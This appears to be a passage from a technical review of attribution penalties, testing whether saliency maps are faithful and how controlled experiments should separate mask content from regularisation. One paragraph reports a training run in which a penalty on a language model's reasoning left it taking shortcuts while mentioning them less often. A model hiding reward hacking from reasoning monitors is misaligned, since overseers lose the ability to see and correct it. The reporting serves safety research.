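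Grad-CAM can highlight a corner that the network does not use because its map is coarse. With the usual 2 × 2 pooling, each cell of the map covers 14 × 14 pixels in this network, half the width of the image, so a high value in a corner cell may come from part of the digit.

In the same comparison, input gradients highlighted 7.3% of the square in the network trained on corrected copies and none of it in the penalised network, although the two were equally accurate. Optimising the map through the penalty pushed the highlighted share below the level found in a network that ignores the square, so the zero overstates the improvement.

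The table also contains evidence that attributions are faithful. Penalising input gradients cut the Grad-CAM score by about two thirds and the LIME score by almost half, though training optimised neither. If input gradients were unrelated to how the network worked, there would be little reason to expect the other scores to change with them. HINT is the exception, since its accuracy rose sharply while its maps hardly improved. Its Grad-CAM score, which it trains on, got worse.

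Training that optimises a model's written reasoning can have a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a high grade without doing the task properly, accidentally acted on a language model's written reasoning. The model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes two further findings from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This second run is the counterpart of a control mask, and it makes the penalty the likely cause of the drop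 in mentions. The first run was small and did not produce a public model. According to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

### Randomised networks

Faithfulness can also be tested without a penalty. At a minimum, a map should depend on the network it is meant to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. The paper also compares maps from a network trained on the real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them.

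Input gradients and Grad-CAM, the two attributions that penalties use most, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients were in between. Their map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers changed. A penalty that squares integrated gradients discards the signs and uses only the magnitudes, which were less sensitive to the network's weights.

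Faithful attributions must depend on the network's weights, but that dependence is far from sufficient. An input gradient depends on the weights and can still be zero for a feature that the network uses, for example where the network's output is flat around a training point.

Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the images. If a picture has one object, maps of a trained and a random network may look alike because there is only one thing to highlight. The paper uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. This is evidence in favour of attributions, although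 telling two separate objects apart is easier than finding a faint cue on top of the intended feature.

### A watermark that may or may not matter

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested attributions on such a cue. They made three training sets from 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a shortcut. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

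The networks trained with the shortcut used it. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images where the watermark followed the same pattern as in training, but 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. The other networks' training data did not link the watermark to dogs. Clark and colleagues then ran five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and measured how much attribution fell on the watermarked area relative to the rest of the image.

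Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. Watermarks also received much less attribution when bright pixels were encoded as low values instead of high ones, although the choice of encoding is arbitrary.

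Clark and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it carries information about the label. Faithfulness depends instead on whether a map shows what the network relies on. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output, and a faithful map should show that. A network trained on the balanced set may use the watermarked pixels to recover the image underneath. High attribution on the watermark is therefore not an error in itself. A more serious problem is that the maps barely distinguish the networks that learned the shortcut from the others. A penalty on these maps would penalize all three kinds of network about equally, although only one kind learned the shortcut.

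The five methods did not include plain input gradients or Grad-CAM, so the result applies most directly to penalties on integrated gradients and related methods.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some methods the problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of baseline inputs μ:

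$$\sum_j\phi_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

For a model that is such a sum, the only attribution for feature j that satisfies both properties is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline. If fⱼ stays fixed near xⱼ but changes further away, where the baseline inputs are, this attribution can take any value while the model's response to small changes in the feature stays the same. Two networks can therefore have identical attributions even if small changes in a shortcut strongly affect the output of one and have no effect on the other.

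Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a network responds to such changes. The theorem implies that their lowest probability of being right among networks that respond, plus their lowest probability of being right among networks that don't, is at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem describes a worst case over every function that a flexible network can represent, and training may rarely produce the functions for which attributions fail. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with experiments on eight standard datasets, in which complete and linear methods also often failed. But they note two important exceptions: attributions can be reliable for linear models, and plain input gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes to the input. The theorem therefore does not apply to the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues,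 although that penalty is limited because realistic changes are not small.

For larger changes to the input, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. A shifted test set is a rough version of this, because it shows how the model behaves when the shortcut changes. Any evidence that a gain on that test set provides about the model's reliance on the shortcut does not depend on the attribution map.

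Tests on altered inputs can also mislead, because patterns of grey can push a network towards a wrong label. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that a saliency method should meet two conditions. The network should give the same label when it sees only a map's top pixels, and it should be impossible to support a wrong label in this way. In one example, a network gave a picture of a bird a probability of at most 0.00001 of being a frog. When they computed a map for "frog" and kept only its top pixels, the frog probability averaged about 0.71 over different numbers of pixels.

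*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete. Suppose one training run produces a network that relies mainly on the shortcut, and another produces an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the intended feature. A ranking that stays the same for both networks is wrong about at least one, unless it is incomplete and leaves the two features unranked. Shortcuts and intended features are usually correlated in the training data, so an attribution map of one unpenalised network may not describe the network from another training run, even if the attribution method is perfectly faithful.

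### Networks built to follow a known rule

Tests of faithfulness would be easier if researchers knew which rule a network follows. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tried to build networks whose rules are known. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. One dataset also has red squares elsewhere in the grid, so the network has to check positions. In the other, every red square is to the left of the circle, so the network can ignore the circle and count all the red squares.

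Belsare and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each dataset. Training began with a grounding loss, which penalises the distance between the boxes the network draws for phrases in the question and the true positions of the objects those phrases refer to. They describe this as training guided by explanations, but it did not prevent the shortcut. The network trained on the easier dataset scored 100% there but 49% on the harder one, and only 8% on some questions with two reference objects. It still answered every question correctly when no spatial relation was involved. Evidently, a network can learn to point at the correct objects and still ignore the relation between them.

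Faithful maps of the two networks should differ, because only one of them depends on the blue circle. MultiViz, a gradient-based method, placed about 44% of the attribution on the relevant objects for both networks. MultiSHAP, a relative of SHAP, placed more there for the network with the shortcut (69%) than for the one that used positions (62%), so someone who used its maps to choose between the networks would have picked the wrong one.

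Some of this may still be faithful, because the network with the shortcut does rely on the red squares, which are among the relevant objects. Belsare and colleagues also count any attribution to other objects as an error, reasoning that changing such an object cannot affect the correct answer. That is true if the change is removing a red square on the right of the circle, but moving the square to the left would change the count. MultiViz's failure to distinguish the networks is harder to reconcile with faithful attributions.

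### Teaching a student model

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measure the quality of attributions by training a model on them. A teacher model labels a set of texts, and an attribution method marks the words that mattered to each decision. A student model learns to imitate the teacher, once from the labels alone and once from the labels and the marked words. The score is how much more often the student agrees with the teacher on new texts when it has trained with the marked words.

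The student doesn't get the marked words for the new texts. This prevents an explanation from encoding the answer, for example by marking the first word for one label and the second word for the other.

The method follows the same reasoning as the inference from a gain to faithfulness, but makes an important improvement by having the student predict the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, instead of the true labels. A gain therefore shows that the explanations contain information that helps to predict the teacher. Of the seven explanation methods tested, attention weights and integrated gradients helped students most, and plain gradients and LIME helped least. The ranking was fairly consistent across different students and ways of using the explanations.

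Attributions can help a student predict the teacher without reflecting how the teacher works. If a teacher is right 90% of the time, marking the words that a person would find relevant helps the student predict the teacher's answers by helping it find the correct ones. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a student on 600 film reviews with true labels, adding passages highlighted by people raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. An attribution method that picked out sensible words could score well for the same reason, even if the teacher used a shortcut. Testing the method on a teacher with a known shortcut would show whether the gain came from faithful attributions or just sensible ones, since only faithful attributions would help the student predict the teacher's mistakes.

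The methods also differed greatly in what they marked as important. For sentiment classification, the top 10% of words ranked by plain gradients and the top 10% ranked by LIME overlapped by 13%, compared with 10% for random choice. The closest pair, integrated gradients and a related method, overlapped by 49%. A gain from penalising one of these attributions is therefore weak evidence about the others.

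Integrated gradients taught students well, but they still showed the outline of a bird when much of the network was random, and they cannot reliably detect local sensitivity. Plain gradients passed the randomisation tests and are correct for very small changes, but they taught students poorly. These tests measure different properties of an attribution, and a gain in accuracy on shifted data does not show which of them a method would pass.

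## Do the findings carry over to language models, vision-language models and robot policies?

Most of the controlled evidence on attribution penalties comes from image classifiers that are small by current standards. Related methods have improved text classifiers, a vision-language model and robot policies, but most of these experiments lack a control mask, so it is hard to tell why the methods helped. The main exception is an experiment on a vision-language model, but its controls don't rule out an important alternative explanation.

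### From pixels to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers take the gradient with respect to the embeddings and combine each token's gradient values into one score. One common method, input × gradient, multiplies each number in the embedding by the corresponding number in the gradient and adds up the products.

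Gradients are likely to measure a model's reliance on a feature less accurately in text than in images. A small change to a word's embedding normally produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word, so the smallest realistic change is to replace or delete a whole token.

Adding up the products also creates a new loophole. If a token has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 5), its score is 1 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0. But in a linear model, replacing it with a token whose embedding is (1, 1) would still change the output by 5.

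For text, annotators mark a rationale, the words they consider the reason for the label, rather than outlining a region. The mask is 0 on these words and 1 on all others. A shortcut word can appear anywhere in a text but is easy to recognise, so a word list can produce masks for a whole dataset.

### A word list for a toxicity classifier

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) used such a list to correct a small convolutional network that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. Ordinary training gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, because words for some identity groups correlated with toxicity in the training data. The penalty was λΣ(aᵢ − tᵢ)², where λ sets the penalty's strength, aᵢ is the integrated-gradients score of word i and tᵢ is its target. Liu and Avci set the target to zero for the listed identity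 terms and did not penalize other words. After training with the penalty, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

They compared the penalty with two methods that use no attributions. One weights comments that contain identity terms ten times as heavily in the loss, and the other replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. They tested the networks on ordinary comments and on template sentences such as "Being ___ is wonderful", filled in with different terms. The last column is the sum of the absolute differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

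| Training method | F1, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap, templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Reweighted comments | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The placeholder achieved about two thirds of the penalty's gain in AUC on the templates, but it lowered F1 on ordinary comments. Liu and Avci suggest that the placeholder discards useful information that the penalty leaves available. If so, the penalised network still used the identity terms in some way, even though their average attributions were close to zero.

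The penalty also raised F1 on ordinary comments, which have the same bias as the training data. Removing a shortcut should not help on those comments, so part of the penalty's effect may come from regularisation. Liu and Avci could have tested this by penalising a list of random words, but they did not.

They also used the penalty in the opposite direction, with a target of 1 for known toxic words. This helped a lot when the network was trained on only 1% or 5% of the data. The gain probably did come from the content of the list, since with the least data, a rule that flagged every comment containing a listed word beat both the penalised and the ordinary network.

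### Rationales and unseen datasets

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, ran a broader test with BigBird-Base, a transformer for long texts. They trained it to classify short snippets of film reviews (SST) as positive or negative, then tested it on product reviews (Amazon), business reviews (Yelp) and long film reviews. For a separate task, classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI.

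The experiments combined three kinds of attribution with six measures of disagreement with the human rationale. The attributions were input × gradient, attention weights from the last layer, and UNIREX, which trains a model to produce the scores. The table shows some of the combinations, with accuracy in percent for the reviews and F1 in percent for the sentence pairs, averaged over three runs. "Absolute" means the average absolute difference between the attribution scores and the rationale, and "ranking" only requires rationale words to score higher than the others.

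| Penalty | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention, absolute | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX, absolute | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |
| Input × gradient, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

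Some penalties clearly helped on unseen datasets while changing little on SST, but the choice of penalty mattered a lot. The ranking version was the best on MNLI, yet it lowered accuracy on long film reviews by 5 points.

The gains are also uncertain. On long film reviews, the standard deviation between runs was 6.8 points without a penalty and 1.3 with the absolute input × gradient penalty. The penalty may have helped partly by preventing an occasional bad run. A penalty based on meaningless rationales might do the same, but Joshi and colleagues' main comparisons include no random or shuffled rationales.

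When general lists of sentiment words replaced the human rationales, training with the absolute input × gradient penalty gave 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, almost the same as with the rationales. Marking each review by hand therefore added little, although the lists also carry meaningful information.

In another experiment, workers spent half an hour marking rationales for 16 of 1,000 reviews. This helped about as much on unseen datasets as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. Sixteen rationales seem too few to teach a network which words matter in general, so a control with random words would be especially informative.

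Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, which come closer to measuring reliance. People edit a text to change its meaning and correct label, and the model succeeds only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. The absolute input × gradient penalty raised this success rate from 73.9% to 81.5% on film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% on sentence pairs.

### What makes a rationale useful

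In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) asked whether human rationales contain the information a model needs. They gave a trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, the rationale instead of the full text. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, this raised accuracy from 68% to 74%.

Carton and colleagues then corrupted the rationales at random. Removing about 40% of the words eliminated the advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. As with the image masks of Ghitu and colleagues, hiding intended features was worse than leaving irrelevant ones visible. However, Carton and colleagues corrupted the inputs of a finished model, so the corruption is not a control for training.

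About a quarter of the rationales led BERT to the wrong answer. Carton and colleagues therefore developed training methods that put more weight on finding all the rationale words or ignored unhelpful rationales. Their network selects words and makes its prediction from them, so it needs no attribution penalty. Accuracy rose by 3% on MultiRC and by 0.4% on E-SNLI. Better annotations may therefore help, but how much depends on the task.

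### Do the penalties make models use the rationale?

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*) measured reliance on rationale words with attribution methods other than the one used in training. They conclude that earlier work overstated the link between attribution penalties and reliance on sensible words. Stronger reliance on such words did not seem to cause the improvements on new kinds of text. This fits the results for HINT and SCR in visual question answering, where meaningless cues worked as well as human ones.

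*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested a penalty on attention weights with four language models and 14 versions of text-classification tasks. Average performance rose on 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The total, 27 of 56 cases, is about what one would expect if the penalty had no overall effect.

The penalty most clearly helped BERT recognise arguments. It raised BERT's F1 by 14% on topics absent from training and by only 1% on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo gained nothing on either kind of topic. Rationales rated more informative by a standard measure did not reliably produce larger gains. Kamp and colleagues compared the penalty only with ordinary training, so even BERT's gain could come from regularisation alone.

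### Large language models

The four models that Kamp and colleagues tested have 110 to 160 million parameters, while current language models have billions. Attributions can also be computed for larger models. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for models with up to about 7 billion parameters, including on prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. To explain a mistake, they subtracted the logit of a correct alternative from the logit of the wrong token and distributed the difference among the tokens of the prompt.

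The results were informative for only some mistakes. Tan and colleagues also analysed only 17 to 41% of the failures on each benchmark, because they required, among other conditions, that the model could recover from the mistake when they substituted a single token. They used attributions to diagnose models, not to train them.

Kamp and colleagues cite an experiment that constrained attention in Llama 2 7B, but its purpose was to produce better explanations. No published experiment appears to have trained a large language model with an attribution penalty, compared it with a control mask and measured accuracy on shifted data. It is therefore unknown whether the results from small classifiers hold for large language models.

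### Rewarding a model for looking at what it describes

For vision-language models, the best-controlled test is Self-Saliency, which Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) applied to Qwen3-VL-8B in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*. This model writes out its reasoning before answering questions about images. Self-Saliency rewards it for attending to the objects it mentions, so the target regions come from the model's own text rather than from a person's view of what should matter.

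After some supervised fine-tuning, Berger and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score rewards correct answers and the right format, plus attention to the right places. For each step s of the reasoning that describes the image, a separate detection model draws boxes around the objects mentioned. If u is the area inside the boxes and A(p) is the model's attention to image patch p, the attention score is

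$$\phi(s)=\frac{\text{average of }A(p)\text{ over }u}{\text{maximum of }A(p)\text{ over the whole image}}$$

The attention comes from only two of the model's attention heads, the units that compute attention weights. Berger and colleagues chose the two heads whose scores correlated most strongly with correct answers.

They evaluated the model on 25 benchmarks covering mathematics, puzzles, spatial reasoning, fine detail, charts, optical illusions and general knowledge. One control used a fixed rectangle in the centre of every image as the target. Another used boxes around objects mentioned in the question rather than in the reasoning. They also retrained an earlier method, Saliency-R1, which uses human-drawn boxes and a different measure of attention. The table gives the mean score, with each benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

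| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Released model | 61.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no attention reward | 63.5 |
| Human-drawn boxes (Saliency-R1) | 63.6 |
| Central rectangle | 63.4 |
| Boxes from the question | 63.3 |
| Boxes from the reasoning (Self-Saliency) | 64.3 |

Training without any attention reward produced much of the gain over the released model. Adding Self-Saliency's reward raised the mean score by another 0.8 points, with higher scores on 16 benchmarks and lower scores on 9. The standard errors for individual benchmarks imply an error of about 0.3 points in each mean, but this excludes variation between training runs.

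The central rectangle tested whether any reward that moved attention inwards might help. Berger and colleagues found that vision-language models give too much attention to the edges and corners of images, while the regions people consider relevant are usually nearer the centre. Rewarding attention to the rectangle did not beat training without an attention reward, and neither did rewarding attention to the question boxes, which pointed the model towards relevant objects. An attention reward in general therefore does not explain the gain.

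However, both controls also differ from Self-Saliency in using the same boxes for all eight responses to a question, so the model can raise its attention score only by changing its attention. With Self-Saliency, it can also raise the score by writing about things it already attends to or about larger regions, which seems to be mostly what it did. Responses became about a third shorter than before reinforcement learning and referred to larger regions. When Berger and colleagues held the text fixed, the share of attention inside the boxes stayed at 0.462 for the two rewarded heads and rose slightly, from 0.612 to 0.621, across all heads in the same layer.

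The benefit may therefore come from shorter or more concrete reasoning rather than better attention. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning without the attention reward might also have shortened the responses. Berger and colleagues did not include a control with boxes taken from a different response or image, which would help to show whether the match between text and attention matters.

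The result also depends on details of the reward. Dividing by the average attention instead of the maximum lowered the mean score to 63.2, slightly below training without an attention reward. The benchmarks test general ability and have no known shortcut that the reward should remove, so a higher score does not show that the model stopped using one.

### Automatic maps for a robot policy

A robot policy chooses actions from camera images. Behaviour cloning trains it to copy an expert's actions, which can teach it shortcuts because anything that appears alongside an action can help to predict it. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, tried to prevent this with maps from a vision-language model. From sample frames of a demonstration, the model describes the task and lists the objects. A detector tracks these objects, and the vision-language model selects those that matter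 for the expert's next action. Each selected object becomes a blurred spot on a map g, which also includes fainter spots from the previous four frames.

The penalty is λ‖(1 − g)·ψ²‖₂, where ψ is the output of the policy's last convolutional layer and 1 − g is the mask. It penalises activations rather than attributions. A zero activation is a stronger guarantee than a zero gradient, because later layers cannot use an area whose activations are always zero. But a network could still evade the penalty by making its activations ten times smaller and the next layer's weights ten times larger, which would cut the penalty a hundredfold without changing any action. Cells inside the map can also carry information from outside it, as with Grad-CAM.

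In a driving simulator, the penalty raised the driving score from 47.8 to 62.4 on the training routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. It also did better than six methods that use human gaze, but its lead over the best of them was smaller than the standard error.

Gong and colleagues then planted a shortcut by adding icons that showed the previous steering, throttle and braking. The penalised policy still scored highest, but its score on the training routes fell from 62.4 to 44.7. The penalty probably reduced the policy's reliance on the icons without removing it.

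With a real robot arm, the penalised policy succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 for ordinary cloning. The tasks were lifting a carrot and pulling a pot, with and without distracting objects in the background. With distractors, the penalised policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and ordinary cloning in 1 of 20. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but it does not show whether the content of the maps caused it.

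Gong and colleagues did not train a policy with random or shuffled maps. Their closest comparison used maps without the previous frames, which raised the driving score by only 2.0 points on the training routes and 3.8 on new ones. So an activation penalty was not enough by itself to produce the full gain. But the maps with previous frames probably leave more of the image unpenalised, so some of their advantage may come from a milder penalty rather than from better information about which objects matter.

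## How can a test tell better features from regularisation alone?

A gain on shifted data can come from the content of the masks, from general smoothing, or from more tuning than the baseline received. To separate these explanations, researchers can train several versions of the same network, called arms, changing one part of the method each time.

### Eight arms to compare with the true masks

| Arm | Rival explanation it tests |
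|---|---|
| No penalty, same data and number of steps | Extra training produced the gain |
| Tuned weight decay | Smaller weights would have been enough |
| Uniform gradient penalty | Smaller gradients everywhere would have been enough |
| Random mask of equal area | Penalising any region of that size would have been enough |
| Masks shuffled between images | The usual position and shape of the masks would have been enough |
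| Inverted mask | Any structured penalty would help, even one on the intended feature |
| Training on masked images | The masks would have helped without attributions |
| Training without the shortcut | The remaining errors come from a hard task and not from the shortcut |

A test needs a separate arm for weight decay because most attribution penalties are used with it. Ghitu and colleagues found that, on the decoy digits, weight decay affected older methods more than the share of images with masks did.

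A random mask should have the same shape as the true one, because penalising scattered pixels is different from penalising a solid block. Researchers should also report how much the random mask overlaps the shortcut, since it will sometimes cover it by chance. A 4 × 4 block placed at random in a 28 × 28 image overlaps a square of the same size in a given corner in only 16 of 625 positions, but a random mask over half the image covers half of the shortcut on average. They should try both a fixed random mask for each image and one that changes at every step, because the changing mask acts like a weak uniform penalty.

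Shuffling keeps everything about the masks except which image each belongs to. Knights used this control when training a vision transformer on human gaze. The true maps strengthened the network's preference for animate objects over inanimate ones by 0.008 in attention density, and the shuffled maps by 0.004. The shuffled maps also made attention more concentrated, by just over a quarter as much as the true maps did. This is likely because people tend to look near the centre of a picture, so even the wrong map contains some correct information.

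For the same reason, a good result with shuffled masks does not show that the masks are meaningless. On Decoy MNIST, a shuffled mask would cover the right corner in a quarter of the images and another corner where the decoy can appear in the rest. Shuffling changes nothing if every image has the same mask, like the circle that Viviano and colleagues used for enlarged hearts. A control could move the circle instead.

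The inverted mask tests whether the direction of the penalty matters. It can push accuracy below the baseline, and when it does, the gap between true and inverted masks overstates the benefit of the true ones.

Researchers can use the accuracy of a model trained without the shortcut as a ceiling to calculate what share of the lost accuracy a penalty recovers. That model has to be tested on the same shifted data as the others. Viviano and colleagues' network for detecting enlarged hearts reached an AUC of 0.93 when trained without the shortcut, but the hospital was unrelated to the disease in its test images. The networks trained with the shortcut were tested on images in which the relation was reversed, so 0.93 is not an exact ceiling for them.

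### Equal penalties and equal tuning

Penalties with the same λ can differ in size between arms. On Decoy MNIST, a uniform penalty sums squared gradients over 784 pixels, while a penalty using the true mask sums them over 16. One solution is to scale λ in each arm so that the penalty starts as the same share of the loss, then try the same multiples of that value, such as 0.1, 1 and 10. Plotting accuracy against λ for every arm is better than reporting one setting because it shows whether a control failed at every strength tested or only at one.

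A control can also be weaker because the network cannot satisfy it. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained a network to find the tips of fatigue cracks in measurements of how a metal surface deforms. After ordinary training, they added a loss that guided its attribution maps towards chosen targets. The targets included two based on the stress field that fracture mechanics predicts around a crack, and two misleading ones that marked corners of the image. The networks matched the misleading targets much less closely, so a difference in accuracy could come from how closely they matched the targets as well as from what the targets marked. Reporting the final value of the penalty in each arm would expose this problem.

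The methods should also get equal amounts of tuning. Heo and colleagues tried four values of λ and four amounts of weight decay for the input-gradient penalty, which makes 16 combinations if they searched them jointly. The contextual-decomposition penalty got four values of λ and the weight decay that suited ordinary training. If two methods are equally good, the accuracy of each varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and validation ranks the settings correctly, then the best of 16 settings is on average 3.5 points above the mean and the best of 4 is 2.1 points above it. The more heavily tuned method therefore looks 1.4 points better.

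Every arm also needs the same training examples. Shrestha and colleagues found that the visual question answering methods HINT and SCR slightly improved accuracy on VQAv2, the dataset without a shift, when they fine-tuned the networks on the whole training set. Accuracy fell when they used only the examples with human cues, as in the VQA-CPv2 experiments. Comparing VQAv2 results from the whole training set with VQA-CPv2 results from only the examples with cues would make the methods appear to help on both datasets.

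### The selection problem

Several research teams, including those of Heo, Viviano, Friedrich and Dembinsky, chose their settings using data that already contained the shift. Viviano's team also used such data to decide when to stop training.

Tuning on shifted data gives any regulariser with an adjustable strength an advantage over a baseline with nothing to adjust, whatever the regulariser's mask covers. Because the shortcut fails on shifted data, tuning on them leads to a penalty strong enough to weaken it, whereas tuning on unshifted data tends to lead to a weak penalty. In the two-feature regression, tuning on unshifted data would give λ = 0 for every mask and leave the test error at 2. Tuning on shifted data would reduce the error to 0.66 even with the uniform penalty.

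A method's settings can matter more than which method is used. On Heo and colleagues' decoy task, worst-case search scored between 16.5% and 74.6%, depending on how far it could change the masked pixels.

There are at least three ways to choose λ without shifted data:

- Ross and colleagues' rule sets λ so that the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal.
- Researchers can fix λ in advance, using a different dataset with a known shortcut.
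- They can set a limit on lost unshifted accuracy, say 3 points, and take the strongest penalty within it. The limit is a guess, because nobody knows beforehand how much accuracy the shortcut was providing.

A fair test reports results with both kinds of selection and gives every arm the same access to shifted data. If the penalty helps only when researchers tune it on shifted images, they should also compare it with the simpler option of adding those images to the training set. They should not use the final test set for any of these choices, and ideally it should break the shortcut in a different way from the validation set.

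### What to measure in every arm

Training accuracy and accuracy on unshifted data show how much the penalty hurts performance, though they also fall when the model gives up a useful shortcut. Accuracy on shifted data and worst-group accuracy show how much the penalty helps. When there are several runs, worst-group accuracy depends on whether the averaging over runs is done before or after picking the worst group. For the input-gradient penalty on skin lesions, Heo and colleagues report 60.2%, the average of each run's worst-group accuracy. Averaging each group's accuracy over the runs and then taking the lowest gives 63.2%, because different groups were worst in different runs.

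Researchers can measure how much a network relies on each feature by editing the shortcut alone, then the intended feature alone, and counting how often the predicted class changes each time. Both edits are needed because a network that gives the same answer to every image responds to neither feature. Relative core sensitivity is a rougher version of this test that compares the effects of noise inside and outside the relevant region.

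Such edits are easy to make in text. Ghitu and colleagues added the word "spielberg" to the start of every positive film review in a training set and "jonah" to the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, one of the two words appeared at random. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 50.0% over the groups and 0.1% in the worst group, roughly as expected from a model that uses only the planted word. The input-gradient penalty raised these figures to 71.4% and 64.7%. Swapping only the planted word in each test review would show how often it still changes the penalised model's prediction.

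Editing an image can leave traces that themselves change the prediction. A sham edit of the same size elsewhere in the background measures this effect. The baseline also needs the edit test. Heo and colleagues painted over the coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs to test three of their methods, but they report no figure for an ordinary network, so we cannot tell how much their training reduced reliance on the patches. The accuracies after the edit also had standard deviations between 9.5 and 17 points over three runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

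Finally, the test should use an attribution method that was not penalised in training. *CAMAL* uses a penalty that favours Grad-CAM attention inside an object's outline, and its main measure of success is how much the network's attention overlaps that outline. For one network on pet photographs, the overlap was 67.1%, compared with 2.5% for a network guided by regions from a general-purpose model. This gap shows that training achieved its own target, but it is little evidence of which features the network relies on.

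### Runs, intervals and overlapping predictions

Two networks trained in the same way can differ because of their random starting weights and the order of the training images, so researchers should treat each training run as one observation. If they use the same set of random seeds in every arm, they can also compare arms seed by seed, which removes some of the noise. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of s, detecting a true difference of d four times out of five takes about 8(s/d)² runs per arm. For a 2-point difference and a standard deviation of 3 points, that is 18 runs. Many of the studies discussed here used three to ten.

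*Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) uses paired tests of this kind for networks that find defects in images. Guidance significantly improved the networks' maps in four of eight settings. In another, a 5.4% improvement just missed significance (p = 0.051), and results for one type of network varied too much between seeds to show a consistent effect. Reporting all eight settings is more informative than choosing one, because an experimenter who tests enough settings will eventually find a significant gain by chance.

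Other designs understate the uncertainty. *CAMAL* uses ten-fold cross-validation, so any two of its training sets share eight ninths of their images. The ten results are therefore not independent, and the intervals are probably too narrow. Shrestha and colleagues averaged their five runs and then compared arms over 5,000 subsets of the test questions, which accounts for differences between questions but not between training runs.

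Researchers who want to claim that two arms are equal should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example 2 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

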